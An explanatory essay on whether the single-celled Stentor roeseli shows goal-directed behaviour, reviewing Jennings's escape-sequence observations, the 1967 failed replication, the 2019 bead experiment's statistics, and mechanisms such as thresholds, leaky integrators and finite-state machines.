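# Does Stentor have goals? Escape, feeding and minimal agency in a single-celled organism

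## Stentor and the disagreement about its behaviour

Stentor is a genus of trumpet-shaped, single-celled organisms that live in ponds and marshy pools. They are enormous for single cells. The largest reach about two millimetres, according to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *The 120-Year-Old Debate*, so they are visible without a microscope. They are ciliates, microbes that swim and feed by beating cilia, the fine hairs on their surface. A Stentor has only one cell, so it cannot have a nervous system. Even so, when something keeps irritating it, it makes several different responses in turn, usually starting with the mildest. Biologists have argued since the early 1900s over how to explain this, and the argument bears on the more general question of what has to go on inside a thing before it makes sense to say that it has a goal.

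### One cell, two ways of living

The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings (1906) described *Stentor roeseli* at length in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms*. Its slender, colourless stalk widens at the top into a disk. Rows of fine cilia run down the stalk, and a ring of much larger cilia beats around the rim of the disk and spirals into a pouch with the mouth at its bottom. The beating pulls water down onto the disk in a vortex. Particles near the middle of the vortex strike the disk, slide into the pouch and circle there a few times, then either enter the mouth or spill out over the edge. Most of what the current carries passes without touching the cell.

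The narrow end, or foot, grips a water plant or a bit of debris with fine threads of living material called the holdfast. *S. roeseli* also secretes mucus, which picks up debris and forms a loose tube around the lower half of the body. The whole cell can contract into the tube in an instant. It stays there for about half a minute, then stretches out and starts feeding again.

Stentor can also let go and swim away using its cilia. Before it settles again, it creeps over surfaces with its disk half open, often for ten or twenty minutes. It then stops and rocks back and forth on one spot for about two minutes while mucus builds up into a new tube, and finally presses its foot down. Moving therefore interrupts feeding for longer than contraction does.

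A single cell can do all this partly because its outer membrane is electrically active. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) point out in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* that ciliate membranes contain channels that respond to voltage and touch and generate action potentials, the kind of electrical pulse that nerve cells use. They also note that *S. roeseli* eats rotifers, animals with about a thousand cells and a nervous system.

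The other species that matters here is *Stentor coeruleus*. It is blue-green, and its main nucleus looks like a string of beads. It has much the same shape as *S. roeseli* but strongly prefers to swim, whereas *S. roeseli* spends most of its time anchored. Most studies of learning in Stentor have used *S. coeruleus*. The choice of species is critical in studies of escape, because if a cell swims off at the first disturbance, an observer can't see what it would have done had it stayed. According to Dexter and colleagues, a well-known 1967 failure to reproduce Jennings's results came from experiments on *S. coeruleus*.

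### The puzzle

When an experimenter releases a cloud of carmine, a red powder, into the water that an anchored *S. roeseli* is drawing towards its mouth, the cell at first carries on and swallows the grains. Then it bends to one side, often twisting on its stalk. If the grains keep coming, the cilia reverse for a moment and drive the water off the disk. If the cell is still in the cloud after that, it contracts into its tube. When it stretches out again and meets the same powder, it contracts at once, without the bending or the reversal. After many such contractions it pulls its foot loose and swims away. A simple build-up of irritation could explain the steps up to the first contraction, but it seems not to explain why the cell later skips the bending and the reversal.

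That is the typical order, though Jennings noted that steps sometimes drop out or change places. Dexter and colleagues used plastic beads instead of carmine and found the same tendency, with a good deal of variation between cells. The change in behaviour needs explaining because the powder is the same in the tenth minute as in the first, but the cell treats it differently.

### Loeb against Jennings

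The physiologist Jacques Loeb rejected the idea that microbes make decisions. In 1899, according to *Time* magazine, he used artificial treatment to make unfertilised sea-urchin eggs develop into swimming larvae, and he looked for equally physical causes of behaviour. He called a directed movement with such a cause a tropism, or "forced movement", and used both terms in the title of his book *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct*.

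According to the theory, when light, heat or a chemical reaches one side of an organism more strongly than the other, it acts directly on the motor parts of that side, for example by making the cilia there beat harder. The body turns, as a rowing boat does when one oar pulls harder than the other, until both sides receive the same stimulation. Its ordinary forward movement then carries it straight away from the source. If the stimulus weakens the beat instead, the same mechanism brings the organism towards the source. Jennings quoted Loeb's wording before attacking it, including his remark that animals move in this way "without will of their own".

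Much of Jennings's attack concerned Loeb's claim that the direction in which an organism turns depends on which side the stimulus strikes. Jennings found that a ciliate turns towards a side fixed by its anatomy. Stentor, for example, always bends away from its mouth side. The stimulus also doesn't have to differ between the two sides of the body; a change in conditions over the whole cell is usually enough to trigger a response. Jennings found one case that partly fitted Loeb's theory. An electric current reverses some of the cilia and leaves others beating normally, so different parts of the cell drive it in different directions at once. He thought the result too ineffective to be a model of normal behaviour, and he added that ciliates never meet such currents in nature.

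A defender of Loeb could give up the geometry and keep the principle that each stimulus has its response. That would make the behaviour a reflex, which Jennings took to mean an invariable reaction to a given stimulus. In the carmine experiment, however, the cell reacted in five different ways (he counted carrying on as one of them) while the external conditions, as far as he could tell, stayed the same. So something in the cell must have changed. Jennings could see no change in its structure, and he called what had changed its "physiological state". He argued that Stentor must have at least five such states.

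The number is less certain than the main point. It assumes that the same state always produces the same response, but chance could also affect the response. Dexter and colleagues found that the choice between contracting again and letting go looks like a fair coin toss, so one state might lead to either. Without some after-effect of earlier events, it is much harder to explain why a cell that first bent away should later contract as soon as the powder arrives.

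None of this made Jennings a vitalist, someone who holds that life obeys principles foreign to inorganic matter. He recognised that anyone who counted the physiological state as part of the cell's physical and chemical make-up could still call the behaviour a reflex. But he replied that human behaviour would then be reflex in the same sense, unless one accepted vitalism. He even praised Loeb's view that nervous systems only accentuate properties that all living material has. The two men disagreed about how much a response varies and how far the cell's present condition determines it, but both could accept that chemical processes produce the response.

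Later writers have drawn the contrast more sharply. The Marine Biological Laboratory says in summary that Jennings credited single cells with agency and Loeb did not. Dexter and colleagues present the Stentor experiments as evidence for agency, meaning a capacity for cellular decision-making, as does Scientific American's *Can a Cell Make Decisions?* This conclusion is stronger than the one Jennings argued for in his 1906 book. He had good evidence that the cell's condition affects its response, but the later writers add a claim about what sort of process selects the response.

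By 1910 most scientists thought that Jennings had the better of the argument. The historian Philip Pauly, whom the Marine Biological Laboratory quotes, called this a "Pyrrhic victory" because American biologists then lost interest in the behaviour of invertebrates. Interest has since returned. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* (Larson, 2023) describes ciliates as a re-emerging system for research on decision-making and learning in single cells.

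### What Jennings claimed about mind

Jennings held that nobody can verify whether an animal is conscious. He therefore defined psychological words by behaviour that an observer could check. An organism perceives a thing if it reacts to it. It chooses if it accepts some things and rejects others in a way that generally serves its life processes. It remembers if past stimuli or reactions have changed its behaviour in a way that suits the conditions better. Stentor perceives, chooses and remembers in these senses. Jennings concluded that behaviour forms a continuous series from microbes to humans.

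After years of watching *Amoeba*, another single-celled hunter, he was also convinced that people would attribute hunger and desire to it as readily as to a dog if it were big enough to meet in daily life. He wrote that if it were the size of a whale, attributing such states to it might save somebody from being eaten. But he said that these impressions do not demonstrate whether the organism is conscious. He argued that talk of desire would help people predict what an *Amoeba* does, and that a description can be useful for prediction without being a true account of what happens inside the organism.

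### Rules, internal states and goals

The old debate tended to conflate three descriptions. Each can be stated using a conditional rule, meaning a disposition to produce response R if condition C holds.

The simplest description is the invariable reflex, in which the response *r* depends only on the stimulus *s*. That is, *r* = *f*(*s*), so the same stimulus always brings the same response.

The next description adds an internal state *q*, a condition of the cell (such as hunger or the after-effect of earlier stimulation) that changes its response to the same stimulus. Now *r* = *f*(*s*, *q*), and *q* changes with what happens to the cell and what the cell does. An ordinary thermostat also has an internal state, the position of its switch. Suppose it turns the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when the room rises above 21. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off,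 depending on which limit the room crossed last.

The third description adds a goal, meaning an outcome towards which a system organises its behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much this requires. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* discusses one undemanding definition.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2025), which covers both organisms and artificial systems, distinguishes the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store information about one. This is a stricter standard than the one in its example of a mouse in a maze, where the mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese if the hypothesis that it is optimising for the cheese predicts its movements well. The whale-sized *Amoeba* would meet that weaker standard on similar grounds.

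The more demanding view usually involves representation, meaning an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour. For example, a woman's false belief that a door leads outside can cause her to walk into a cupboard. A chemical change in Stentor does not count as a representation just because it rises and falls with the amount of carmine. One would also have to explain how the change could be mistaken.

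A woman looking for a way out of a strange room might try the door, then the window, then bang on the wall. From outside, this sequence looks rather like Stentor's. She may be following a memorised list, moving to the next item whenever the last one leaves her still in the room. Or she may have the outcome of being outside in mind and choose each act because she expects it to get her there. We can tell which by changing what she knows. If she is choosing by outcome, she will leave the window alone once we tell her that it opens onto a ten-metre drop, without having to try it first. She will also use a hatch that was on no list if we show it to her. Someone who only follows the list will still try the window and will ignore the hatch.

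The list is an example of a single level of conditionals, a set of rules that each lead directly from a condition, which may include internal states, to a response. There is still only one level even if there are a great many rules, some override others, and each response leaves a trace that determines which rule applies next. A second level is present when a further process estimates the outcome of each possible response and selects one on that basis.

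A changed response is therefore not enough to show that Stentor has a goal. If the stimulus really stayed the same and the change was not due to chance, the response cannot depend on the stimulus alone (*r* = *f*(*s*)). But either a list of responses or a choice by outcome could produce the change.

Jennings remarked that the final result of an organism's action seems somehow to be present at the beginning, and then explained how lower organisms manage without any such thing. A harmful condition causes changes in behaviour, which continue for as long as the condition does. Many of these changes may not help, but if the surroundings allow it, one eventually takes the organism out of the harmful condition, and the changes stop. This account doesn't require the organism to have any information about the final result. Yet when Jennings summed up the Stentor experiments, he wrote that each new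 step depends on the "ineffectiveness" of the steps before it. A reader can easily take this to mean that the cell compares what it got with what it wanted, though he made clear in a footnote that he was not claiming that Stentor perceives these relations. The continued arrival of carmine, together with some trace of the last response, would be enough to produce each new step.

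## The escape sequence and its replication

Jennings described his Stentor experiments first in *On the Behavior of Fixed Infusoria* (1902) and again in *Modifiability of Behavior in Infusoria, and Behavior under Natural Conditions*, the better-known account, a chapter of his 1906 book. "Infusoria" is an old word for ciliates and similar pond microbes. The two accounts agree on the main course of events, but the 1902 paper includes more of the timings and exceptions. Some of these matter when comparing his animals with the ones that Dexter and colleagues filmed more than a century later.

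### What Jennings did and saw

Jennings drew a glass tube out to a very fine point, filled it with water containing carmine or ground sepia (a dark pigment), and held the point near the disk of an anchored *S. roeseli*. If the particles were small, loose, not too numerous and free of irritating chemicals, the cell went on feeding indefinitely. A gentle touch on the edge of the disk made the cell bend towards the object. When Jennings slowly pulled a bit of soft debris aside, the cell bent to follow it.

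A dense cloud of particles, or the slight chemical irritation from carmine, made the cell bend away from its mouth side. Because it always bent in this direction, it sometimes moved towards the source of the irritation, and then bent again. Jennings found that bending worked more often than one might expect, at least when the cloud was small. The cilia usually reversed only after the cell had bent, but sometimes they reversed first. If the particles kept coming, the cilia reversed two or three times in quick succession.

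Jennings thought the most interesting moment came after the first contraction. As the cell stretches out again, its disk unfolds and its cilia start to beat before it reaches full length, so the current brings in more carmine if the cloud is still there. The cell then skipped the milder responses and contracted at once, and did so each time it unfolded, usually for ten to fifteen minutes. Contracting and stretching out again took 40 to 50 seconds, which allows for about 12 to 20 contractions.

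The two accounts of this stage differ slightly. The 1906 chapter says that after each contraction the cell stays in its tube a little longer than it did at first. The 1902 paper says that this often happened, but that more often the interval hardly changed until near the end. A steady lengthening would suggest that something builds up in the cell over the whole ten or fifteen minutes, but the 1902 description supports that idea less.

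Finally the cell contracts violently several times, without stretching out in between, until its foot tears loose. Since the contractions break its hold, the cell may be mechanically unable to detach without contracting first. It then swims out of the open end of the tube. If that route would take it back into the carmine, it may force its way out backwards through the tube instead.

Jennings got the same series of responses using chemicals without particles, including weak solutions of salt, hydrochloric acid and the dye methylene blue. Cane sugar also produced the series, which he attributed to osmosis. So did the red liquid left after he filtered the grains out of a mixture of carmine and water, which means carmine irritates Stentor partly as a chemical. He also noted that a very powerful stimulus can make the cell contract immediately. The response depends on the strength of the irritation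 as well as on what has happened to the cell before, and an experimenter who lets the strength gradually increase could produce mild responses followed by drastic ones for that reason alone.

Jennings watched undisturbed cells continuously for an hour or more and saw none contract, which is a useful control for contraction. He was less sure how long the effect of earlier irritation lasts. He wrote in 1906 that after a quiet spell the cell apparently starts with the mild responses again, but that nobody had settled the matter and the experiment would be very hard to do. Dexter and colleagues point out that he described a typical animal and did not address how much individuals vary.

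### The failure of 1967

Reynierse and Walsh (1967) tried to reproduce these results and could not. They worked in the behaviourist tradition, which explained behaviour mainly by an animal's environment and paid little attention to what was inborn. According to Dexter and colleagues, Reynierse and Walsh treated Jennings's observations as a possible case of classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal because the signal has repeatedly preceded something that already provokes a response. A dog, for example, comes to salivate at the sound of a bell that precedes its food. In the 1967 experiment, the signal was a prod with a dissecting needle, and the provoking event was a squirt of carmine.

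Jennings exposed his cells repeatedly to one irritant, with no signal to predict it, and did not claim that they could learn one. A cell could bend, reverse its cilia, contract and detach exactly as he described without ever responding to a prod as a sign that carmine was coming. The conditioning design was therefore a poor test of his claim, whatever the result.

The choice of species also weakened the replication. Reynierse and Walsh could not obtain *S. roeseli*, so they used *S. coeruleus*, and their animals quickly swam off whenever carmine arrived, whatever the experimental condition. Jennings's 1906 chapter gives a reason to expect this, arguing that a free-swimming ciliate can escape most harmful stimuli just by swimming away, whereas an attached one needs a wider range of responses. The carmine must have been irritating enough, since it drove the animals off.

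Even so, the negative verdict lasted. Dexter and colleagues quote a December 2009 personal communication from David Wood, who had studied learning in Stentor. Wood said that Jennings's account "makes good reading" but had not proved reproducible, and he cited the 1967 work as evidence. According to Science News, Gunawardena tracked down the major replication attempts and found that all of them had used a more mobile species than Jennings's.

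### Beads instead of carmine

Dexter and colleagues bought *S. roeseli* from a supplier who collected it from a golf-club pond near Manchester. They confirmed the species from its shape, its worm-like nucleus and its colourless granules. Even with the right species, carmine rarely provoked avoidance. Carmine comes from cochineal insects, and the team suggest that its composition may have changed since Jennings's day. They admit that they could easily have concluded that his procedure did not work.

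They tried alumina, glass and sand before settling on polystyrene beads about two thousandths of a millimetre across. The beads came in water with 0.1 per cent sodium azide, a preservative that is poisonous to cells. This mixture reliably produced avoidance. The team placed a glass needle beside the cell's mouth and connected it to a raised reservoir. They opened and closed a tap by hand to let gravity push out a pulse of beads, and gave the next pulse when the cell seemed to have returned to rest. Over 18 days between November 2014 and January 2015, they made 57 videos of 70 animals, at seven frames a second.

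A string of letters records what the animal did in each video. R is rest, p is a pulse of beads, B is bending, C is contraction and D is detachment. A is "ciliary alteration", a change in the ciliary beat that drives water away from the mouth. One animal's string is RpACpABCD. It was at rest when the first pulse came, then altered its ciliary beat and contracted. After a second pulse it altered its beat again, bent, contracted and detached. A number after C is the number of contractions in a row, so RpAC20 describes an animal that altered its beat after one pulse and then contracted twenty times.

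Detachment is obvious, and contraction is usually a sudden collapse. Bending is the most ambiguous of these behaviours because a resting animal may already be bent. The team counted any change in position or orientation relative to the needle, other than a contraction, as bending if it followed stimulation. That definition does not clearly separate a cell that bends from one pushed by the jet of water. Bending and ciliary alteration also often happened together, which made it hard to tell which had started first, so the team analysed them as a single step. The experiment therefore cannot confirm Jennings's observation that bending usually comes before reversal.

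### What the 70 animals did

The first three rows of the table give Dexter and colleagues' own results. They also published every sequence, and the other three rows are counts from those sequences of patterns they did not test. The two groups of 44 are different sets of animals.

| Pattern | Number of animals |
|---|---|
| Contracted before detaching | 44 of the 44 that detached |
| Bent or altered ciliary beat before detaching | 30 of the 44 that detached |
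| Bent or altered ciliary beat before the first contraction | 40 of the 44 that did both |
| Showed all four behaviours, in any order | 16 of 70 |
| Showed exactly A, B, C and D, once each, after one pulse | 4 of 70 |
| Contracted once after one pulse and then detached, with no milder response | 11 of 70 |

The team compared the first three counts with what coin tosses would give. If each animal were as likely to show a pattern as not, about half of *N* animals would show it, with a standard deviation of √*N*/2. The *z*-score measures how many standard deviations separate the observed number *o* from that half:

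*z* = |*o* − *N*/2| / (√*N*/2)

By chance alone, the expected count among 44 animals is 22, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. The counts of 44, 30 and 40 therefore have *z*-scores of 6.6, 2.4 and 5.4, and chance rarely produces a score above 2.

The 40 of 44 result is the best evidence that the behaviour has an order. It could have come out differently, because a cell can contract first and bend later, and four did something like this. Fifty per cent is also a high estimate of how often chance would produce this order. Several animals contracted many times but altered their beat only once or twice, so shuffling their responses at random would usually put a contraction first.

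The 44 of 44 is less informative, despite being the higher score. Detachment ends the sequence, so the count shows only that every animal that detached had contracted at some point, which is to be expected if contraction loosens the foot, as Jennings's description suggests. Of the 26 animals that stayed attached, 25 contracted too. The 30 of 44 has a similar weakness. Of the animals that detached, 68 per cent had bent or altered their beat, but so had 15 of the 26 that stayed (58 per cent).

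Only 16 animals showed all four behaviours, and only 22 of the 70 bent at all, although Jennings usually saw bending first. The most drastic shortcut, in which a cell contracted once and left, was more common than the sequence ABCD. Williams, in *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions*, quotes the cell biologist Wallace Marshall as saying that the work shows a single cell choosing among several responses "in a defined order". The data support a strong tendency for the mild responses to come before contraction, but most of these animals behaved much less regularly than "defined" suggests.

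Cells in the 2019 data also typically detached after far fewer contractions than Jennings described. His cells typically kept contracting for ten to fifteen minutes before they let go. In the 2019 data, 25 of the 44 animals that detached did so after a single contraction, and none contracted more than ten times first. Some animals stayed attached throughout, including one that contracted after each of thirteen pulses. Perhaps the beads and azide were a harsher stimulus than Jennings's carmine, or perhaps his description of a typical animal left out a lot of variation.

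In a popular explanation of the sequence, given by the Marine Biological Laboratory, Stentor puts off leaving because finding a new place to attach is risky and uses a lot of energy. Dexter and colleagues offer a similar idea as speculation: a series of milder responses could save a cell from giving up a rich hunting ground. These benefits may well be why the milder responses evolved, but they do not explain why 11 animals skipped them and left after one contraction, unless the stimulus was so strong that staying would have been worse than leaving.

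### Do the mild responses disappear after a contraction?

Jennings was most interested in what happened when a cell that had already contracted met the irritant again. The statistical tests leave this out because they compare only the first time each behaviour appeared.

The published sequences allow a rough check. Twenty animals bent or altered their ciliary beat first and then contracted at least twice. As Jennings would have predicted, the mild responses did not return after the first contraction in 13 of them, but they did return in the other seven. For example, the animal with the string RpACpABCD altered its beat and bent after the second pulse, even though it had contracted after the first.

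These seven do not refute Jennings, because they were stimulated differently. He kept the carmine in place so that it struck the cell as soon as the disk unfolded. Dexter and colleagues usually waited until the cell seemed to be at rest before giving another pulse, and Jennings thought that a quiet period brings the mild responses back. It is unknown whether the wait made the difference in these seven. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the interval between stimuli and see how long a cell keeps skipping the mild responses.

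This matters more than the overall order for understanding what goes on inside the cell, because growing irritation alone could produce the order. The 2019 experiment confirmed that the cells give these responses and that the milder ones tend to come first. It provides much weaker support for a lasting after-effect of earlier contractions. Dexter and colleagues found that the data on whether a cell contracts again or detaches fit a process with no memory.

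### How far the design can be trusted

The largest problem is that nobody knows how strong the stimulus was at each moment. Jennings could apparently aim his tube accurately at the mouth. The 2019 team could only release beads near the cell, and they say they could not tell whether it was reacting to the arrival of a pulse, its length, or azide that had built up over several pulses. If azide did build up, the cell may have contracted or left because later pulses exposed it to a higher dose. The dose could also have risen within a single pulse as more beads reached the disk, which would fit the four animals that went through A, B, C and D after one pulse. The team do not report any trials with azide alone, or with the same beads and no azide, that would separate the effects of the azide and the beads.

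Carmine had a milder version of the same problem, since Jennings showed that it irritates Stentor both chemically and through its particles. But the dose is less likely to explain why a cell stopped bending in his experiment, because he kept one cloud near the cell and saw the cell contract again as soon as the current resumed. Still, he could not measure how much carmine reached the disk each time.

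Fitting the pulses to each animal caused further problems. The team decided when a cell had returned to rest, and they acknowledge that it might have responded again if they had waited longer. They therefore could not tell which pulse had caused which response, and analysed only the order of the responses. Animals also received different numbers of pulses, so one that stayed attached after a single pulse had fewer chances to leave than one that received six. A fixed schedule would have let the team compare animals directly.

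The team had also not set aside time to watch each cell before stimulating it, and they realised only during the analysis that they needed to. They went back to the footage from before the first pulse and reported one of the four behaviours in 10 of 70 cases (14 per cent). Nine of these were bending or ciliary alteration, and the tenth was a contraction that an accidental pulse may have caused. Half of the recordings had 30 seconds or less of this footage, and four had none. The footage totals about 45 minutes, less than Jennings spent watching a single undisturbed animal.

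This affects some behaviours more than others. Both studies indicate that undisturbed cells rarely contract, so the contractions after a pulse were almost certainly responses to it. Undisturbed cells do sometimes bend or change their ciliary beat, so some of those movements in the table may not have been responses to the beads. Such spontaneous movements would add noise to the count of 40 in 44, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it, because they would have to occur before the first contraction again and again, often in the short time between a pulse and the contraction that followed.

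Dexter and colleagues also considered whether they had unintentionally steered the animals. They call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended cues from its questioners. In one recording, two cells received the same pulse and both contracted, but only one let go. The team take this as evidence against hidden cues, and consider the order of the responses stronger evidence. To produce that order by cueing, they would have had to learn, without noticing, how to bring out each behaviour at the right moment, which they find implausible.

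It is implausible, but an experimenter can affect the order without any such skill. If each pulse added azide to the droplet, repeated pulses would make the stimulus stronger, and cells that react mildly to weak irritation and drastically to strong irritation would then show the observed order. The pair of cells does not rule this out either, because they may have received different amounts from the same pulse, or one may have been more sensitive. The recording shows that two cells can respond differently to a shared pulse, which is a separate matter from one cell changing its response.

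Conditions on the day might also have affected the animals, so the team tested whether the numbers of contractions per animal on different days could have come from the same distribution. Without the animal that contracted twenty times after one pulse, the *p*-value was 0.11, meaning that variation at least this large would occur about one time in nine if the day made no difference. Including that animal lowered the value to 0.07. Neither value meets the usual threshold of 0.05, but the team accept that the setting may have had some influence that they could not separate from differences between individuals.

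### Since 2019

As of October 2026, no other laboratory appears to have published a repeat of the bead experiment, so the modern evidence for the sequence rests on 70 animals from one pond. Research on the genus has continued with other questions and species. MBL's *Newly discovered Stentor species can learn* (2026), for instance, reports on *Stentor stipatus*, but evidence of learning in that species would not show whether *S. roeseli* goes through Jennings's sequence. In a repeat, researchers could watch each cell undisturbed for as long as Jennings did, then give pulses of known strength on a fixed schedule, with beads alone for some cells and azide alone for others.

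## Control rules that would produce the escape sequence

In his textbook chapter *Operant Behavior*, the psychologist John Staddon analyzes the escape sequence in terms of the effort each response takes. Bending takes little effort and lets the cell go on feeding, while the later responses take more but are more likely to get rid of the irritant. A cell would therefore do well to match its effort to the danger, and Staddon points out that several quite different mechanisms could produce this match.

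The escape sequence could come from fixed thresholds, irritation that builds up, a finite-state machine, or a rule that selects a new response because the previous one failed. Only the last rule requires the cell to have information about whether a response worked.

### Fixed thresholds

In the simplest mechanism, each response has its own threshold, and only the current strength of the irritation matters. The cell bends when the irritation passes a low threshold, reverses its cilia at a higher one, contracts at a still higher one, and lets go at the highest. It keeps no trace of what happened before.

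If the irritation grows steadily, such a cell goes through Jennings's sequence in order. If the irritant arrives at full strength, the cell contracts immediately, as Jennings saw with very powerful stimuli. But if the strength stays constant, the response doesn't change. Jennings's carmine experiment therefore counts against this mechanism, if the cloud really was constant. The bead experiment doesn't count against it, because the dose may have risen.

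### Irritation that builds up

Suppose instead that the thresholds apply to some quantity *x* inside the cell, such as the concentration of an ion, which rises during irritation and leaks away afterwards:

d*x*/d*t* = *s* − *x*/*τ*

Here *τ* is the time *x* takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its value once the irritant has gone. Engineers call this rule a leaky integrator. A constant cloud of carmine now produces bending, then reversal, then contraction, because *x* keeps rising until it levels off at *sτ*. A weak irritant might therefore never get the cell past bending, however long it lasted.

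If the leak is slow enough to ignore, *x* is strength multiplied by time, and doubling the concentration halves the time to each response. Staddon proposes a rule of this form, in which the risk to the cell is the product of concentration and time, and each response occurs within a particular band of risk. He also describes a simpler version in which a clock starts when the carmine arrives and the cell changes its response at set times. He presents both rules as descriptions of the cell's behavior and does not specify what chemistry would carry them out.

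A build-up can also explain why a cell that has contracted once skips the milder responses when it meets the carmine again. If *τ* were five minutes, *x* would still be at about 90 per cent of its earlier level after half a minute in the tube, and a little more carmine would push it back above the contraction threshold. After a few minutes in clean water, the cell would start with a response between bending and contraction in the sequence. After an hour, *x* would be close to zero and the cell would start with bending again.

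Staddon suggests another mechanism, in which the thresholds change. The responses compete, and the one with the lowest threshold blocks the rest. As the cell keeps bending, habituation raises the threshold for bending until it exceeds the threshold for reversal, and reversal takes over. Reversal then gives way to contraction in the same way. The cell switches responses because it has performed one for some time, rather than because of its exposure to the irritant, as in the leaky integrator.

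### A finite-state machine

In *Cellular Cognition*, a commentary on the bead experiment, Marshall (2019) compares Stentor to a digital circuit. In combinatorial logic, the output depends only on the present inputs. In sequential logic, inputs move the circuit through a series of states, and the state determines the output, as in a traffic light. Electronic circuits store these states in flip-flops, which stay in one of two positions until they are reset. Marshall points out that cells have a chemical equivalent. An enzyme can attach a phosphate group to a protein, and the group stays there until another enzyme removes it.

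A cell with fixed thresholds uses combinatorial logic, in which the output depends only on the present input. A finite-state machine uses sequential logic. It has a fixed number of states, and its next state and output depend on its present state and input. Four states would be enough for Stentor. In the first, the cell is fresh, and irritation makes it bend and moves it to the second. In the second, the same irritation makes it reverse its cilia and moves it to the third. In the third, irritation makes it contract and moves it to the fourth, where it either contracts again or lets go. Two flip-flops could store the current state, since they have four combined settings.

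Staddon considers a machine with a single path, which he calls a reflex chain. The cell repeats each response until it has done it "enough", by number or by time, then moves to the next if the irritant is still there. He doubts that Stentor works like this, because each step in a chain requires the one before it, and Stentor sometimes skips steps. A machine with branches can skip steps. For example, irritation might usually make a fresh cell bend but occasionally make it contract straight away.

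Marshall concludes from the defined order of the responses that cells "must have some form of sequential logic". The bead data don't justify "must", because a cell with fixed thresholds would go through the same responses in the same order as the dose of azide rose. Jennings's observations support the conclusion better, but a build-up of irritation would also explain them. A machine with enough states behaves much like a smoothly rising quantity. An experimenter could still distinguish the four-state machine from a leaky integrator by giving some cells weak pulses and others strong ones, all above the level needed to provoke a response. If each pulse advances the machine by one state, the response should depend on the number of pulses and not on their strength.

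### Selection because the last response failed

The Marine Biological Laboratory describes Stentor as trying the next option only if the previous one didn't succeed. Like Jennings's word "ineffectiveness", this could mean only that the irritant is still there, and a build-up or a state machine can respond to that without registering any failure. Marshall mentions a stronger interpretation that people have given Jennings, that the cell can learn "which behaviors worked and which didn't". To do that, the cell would have to store some connection between bending and the irritation that followed it.

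In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) quote Jennings's view that after experience the organism reacts "in a more effective way than before". The later responses are more effective, as Jennings said, because contraction shuts the irritant out every time, while bending only sometimes avoids it. But if evolution has placed contraction after bending, the later responses will be more effective whether or not the cell registers the effects of its responses.

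To find out whether it does, an experimenter could control which response stops the irritant. Anchored cells would sit in a current that can switch quickly between clean water and irritant. For one group, the irritant stops as soon as the cell bends but continues if the cell reverses its cilia. For another group, reversal stops it and bending doesn't. Each cell has a partner that gets the irritant at exactly the same times, whatever the partner does. After several rounds, all the cells get the irritant continuously.

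If the cells register success, a cell for which bending or reversal worked should use that response more than its partner does. If irritation just builds up, there should be no consistent difference, because both cells in a pair have had the same exposure. The experimenter would need to see the cells clearly enough to tell bending from reversal.

| Mechanism | Constant irritant | Irritant returns after a pause | Irritant stops only when the cell bends |
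|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | Same response throughout | Same response as before | No more bending than in the partner |
| Build-up | Stronger responses over time, sooner at higher doses | Milder start after a longer pause | No more bending than in the partner |
| Four-state machine | Moves on one step at a time | Same step, unless the state has reset | No more bending than in the partner |
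| Selection by failure | Drops responses that have not stopped the irritant | Depends on how long the trace of failure lasts | More bending than in the partner |

Even a positive result could come from a simple rule, such as repeating whatever the cell was doing when the irritation stopped. The cell could follow that rule using information about a past success, without estimating what each response would achieve, so the result would not establish a second level of control above the conditional rules.

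Staddon compares Stentor with the cats that the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut in puzzle boxes. Both animals keep changing what they do until the unpleasant situation ends. But a cat that has learned to get out will still escape faster a week later, whereas Staddon says that a Stentor given carmine again after 24 hours will "almost certainly" behave as it did the first time. He doubts that this is because the cell can't store a change for that long, since very simple organisms keep track of yearly rhythms. He thinks it more likely that Stentor can't tell carmine from many other chemicals, in which case remembering what worked against carmine would be of little use. This explanation is plausible, but Staddon reports no experiment with a 24-hour gap, so the difference itself still needs testing.

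### The coin toss

Dexter and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to only one step, the one from contraction to letting go. Suppose that after each contraction a cell lets go with probability *p*, regardless of how often it has contracted before. The chance that it is still attached after one contraction is 1 − *p*, after two it is (1 − *p*)², and in general:

share still attached after *k* contractions = (1 − *p*)^*k*

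Dexter and colleagues found that the share of animals still attached fell roughly as *e*^(−0.689*k*). The two expressions match if 1 − *p* = *e*^(−0.689), or about 0.50. So *p* is also about 0.50, and 12.5 per cent of the animals should still be attached after three contractions. The table compares this prediction with the published sequences of the 44 animals that detached (author's count).

| Contractions | Still attached, fair coin | Still attached, observed |
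|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43% (19 animals) |
| 2 | 25% | 23% (10) |
| 3 | 12.5% | 16% (7) |
| 4 | 6.3% | 11% (5) |
| 5 | 3.1% | 9% (4) |
| 6 | 1.6% | 2% (1) |

In the model that Dexter and colleagues propose, a contracted cell can return to rest at a rate *r* or detach at a rate *d*, and the outcome depends on which happens first. The chance of detaching is *p* = *d*/(*r* + *d*), which is one half when the two rates are equal. A cell wouldn't need a separate mechanism for choosing at random to behave this way.

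This is a memoryless process. A cell that has contracted five times is no more likely to let go next time than a cell that has contracted once, so the last step requires no count of contractions and no accumulated irritation. This is evidence against a simple build-up, in which each contraction would make leaving more likely, and against the idea that the cell leaves because contraction has repeatedly failed. Earlier steps could still depend on memory. For example, a cell might need some trace of past irritation to go from bending to contracting, and then have a constant chance of letting go.

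However, the fit leaves out the 26 animals that stayed attached, so it overstates the chance of letting go. Suppose each cell had a 25 per cent chance of letting go after each contraction, and the experimenters watched each cell for three contractions. A quarter of all the cells would leave after the first contraction, but they would make up 43 per cent of the cells that left (author's calculation).

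The 26 animals that stayed contracted 81 times in total, and the 44 that left contracted 93 times. The animals therefore left after about 25 per cent of contractions, or 44 of 174 (author's calculation). Without the animal that contracted twenty times, the figure is 29 per cent. Dexter and colleagues ask how the cell's molecules produce a 50-50 choice so accurately, and suggest that game theory might explain why the choice is random. If the chance of leaving is closer to a quarter, there may be no 50-50 choice to explain.

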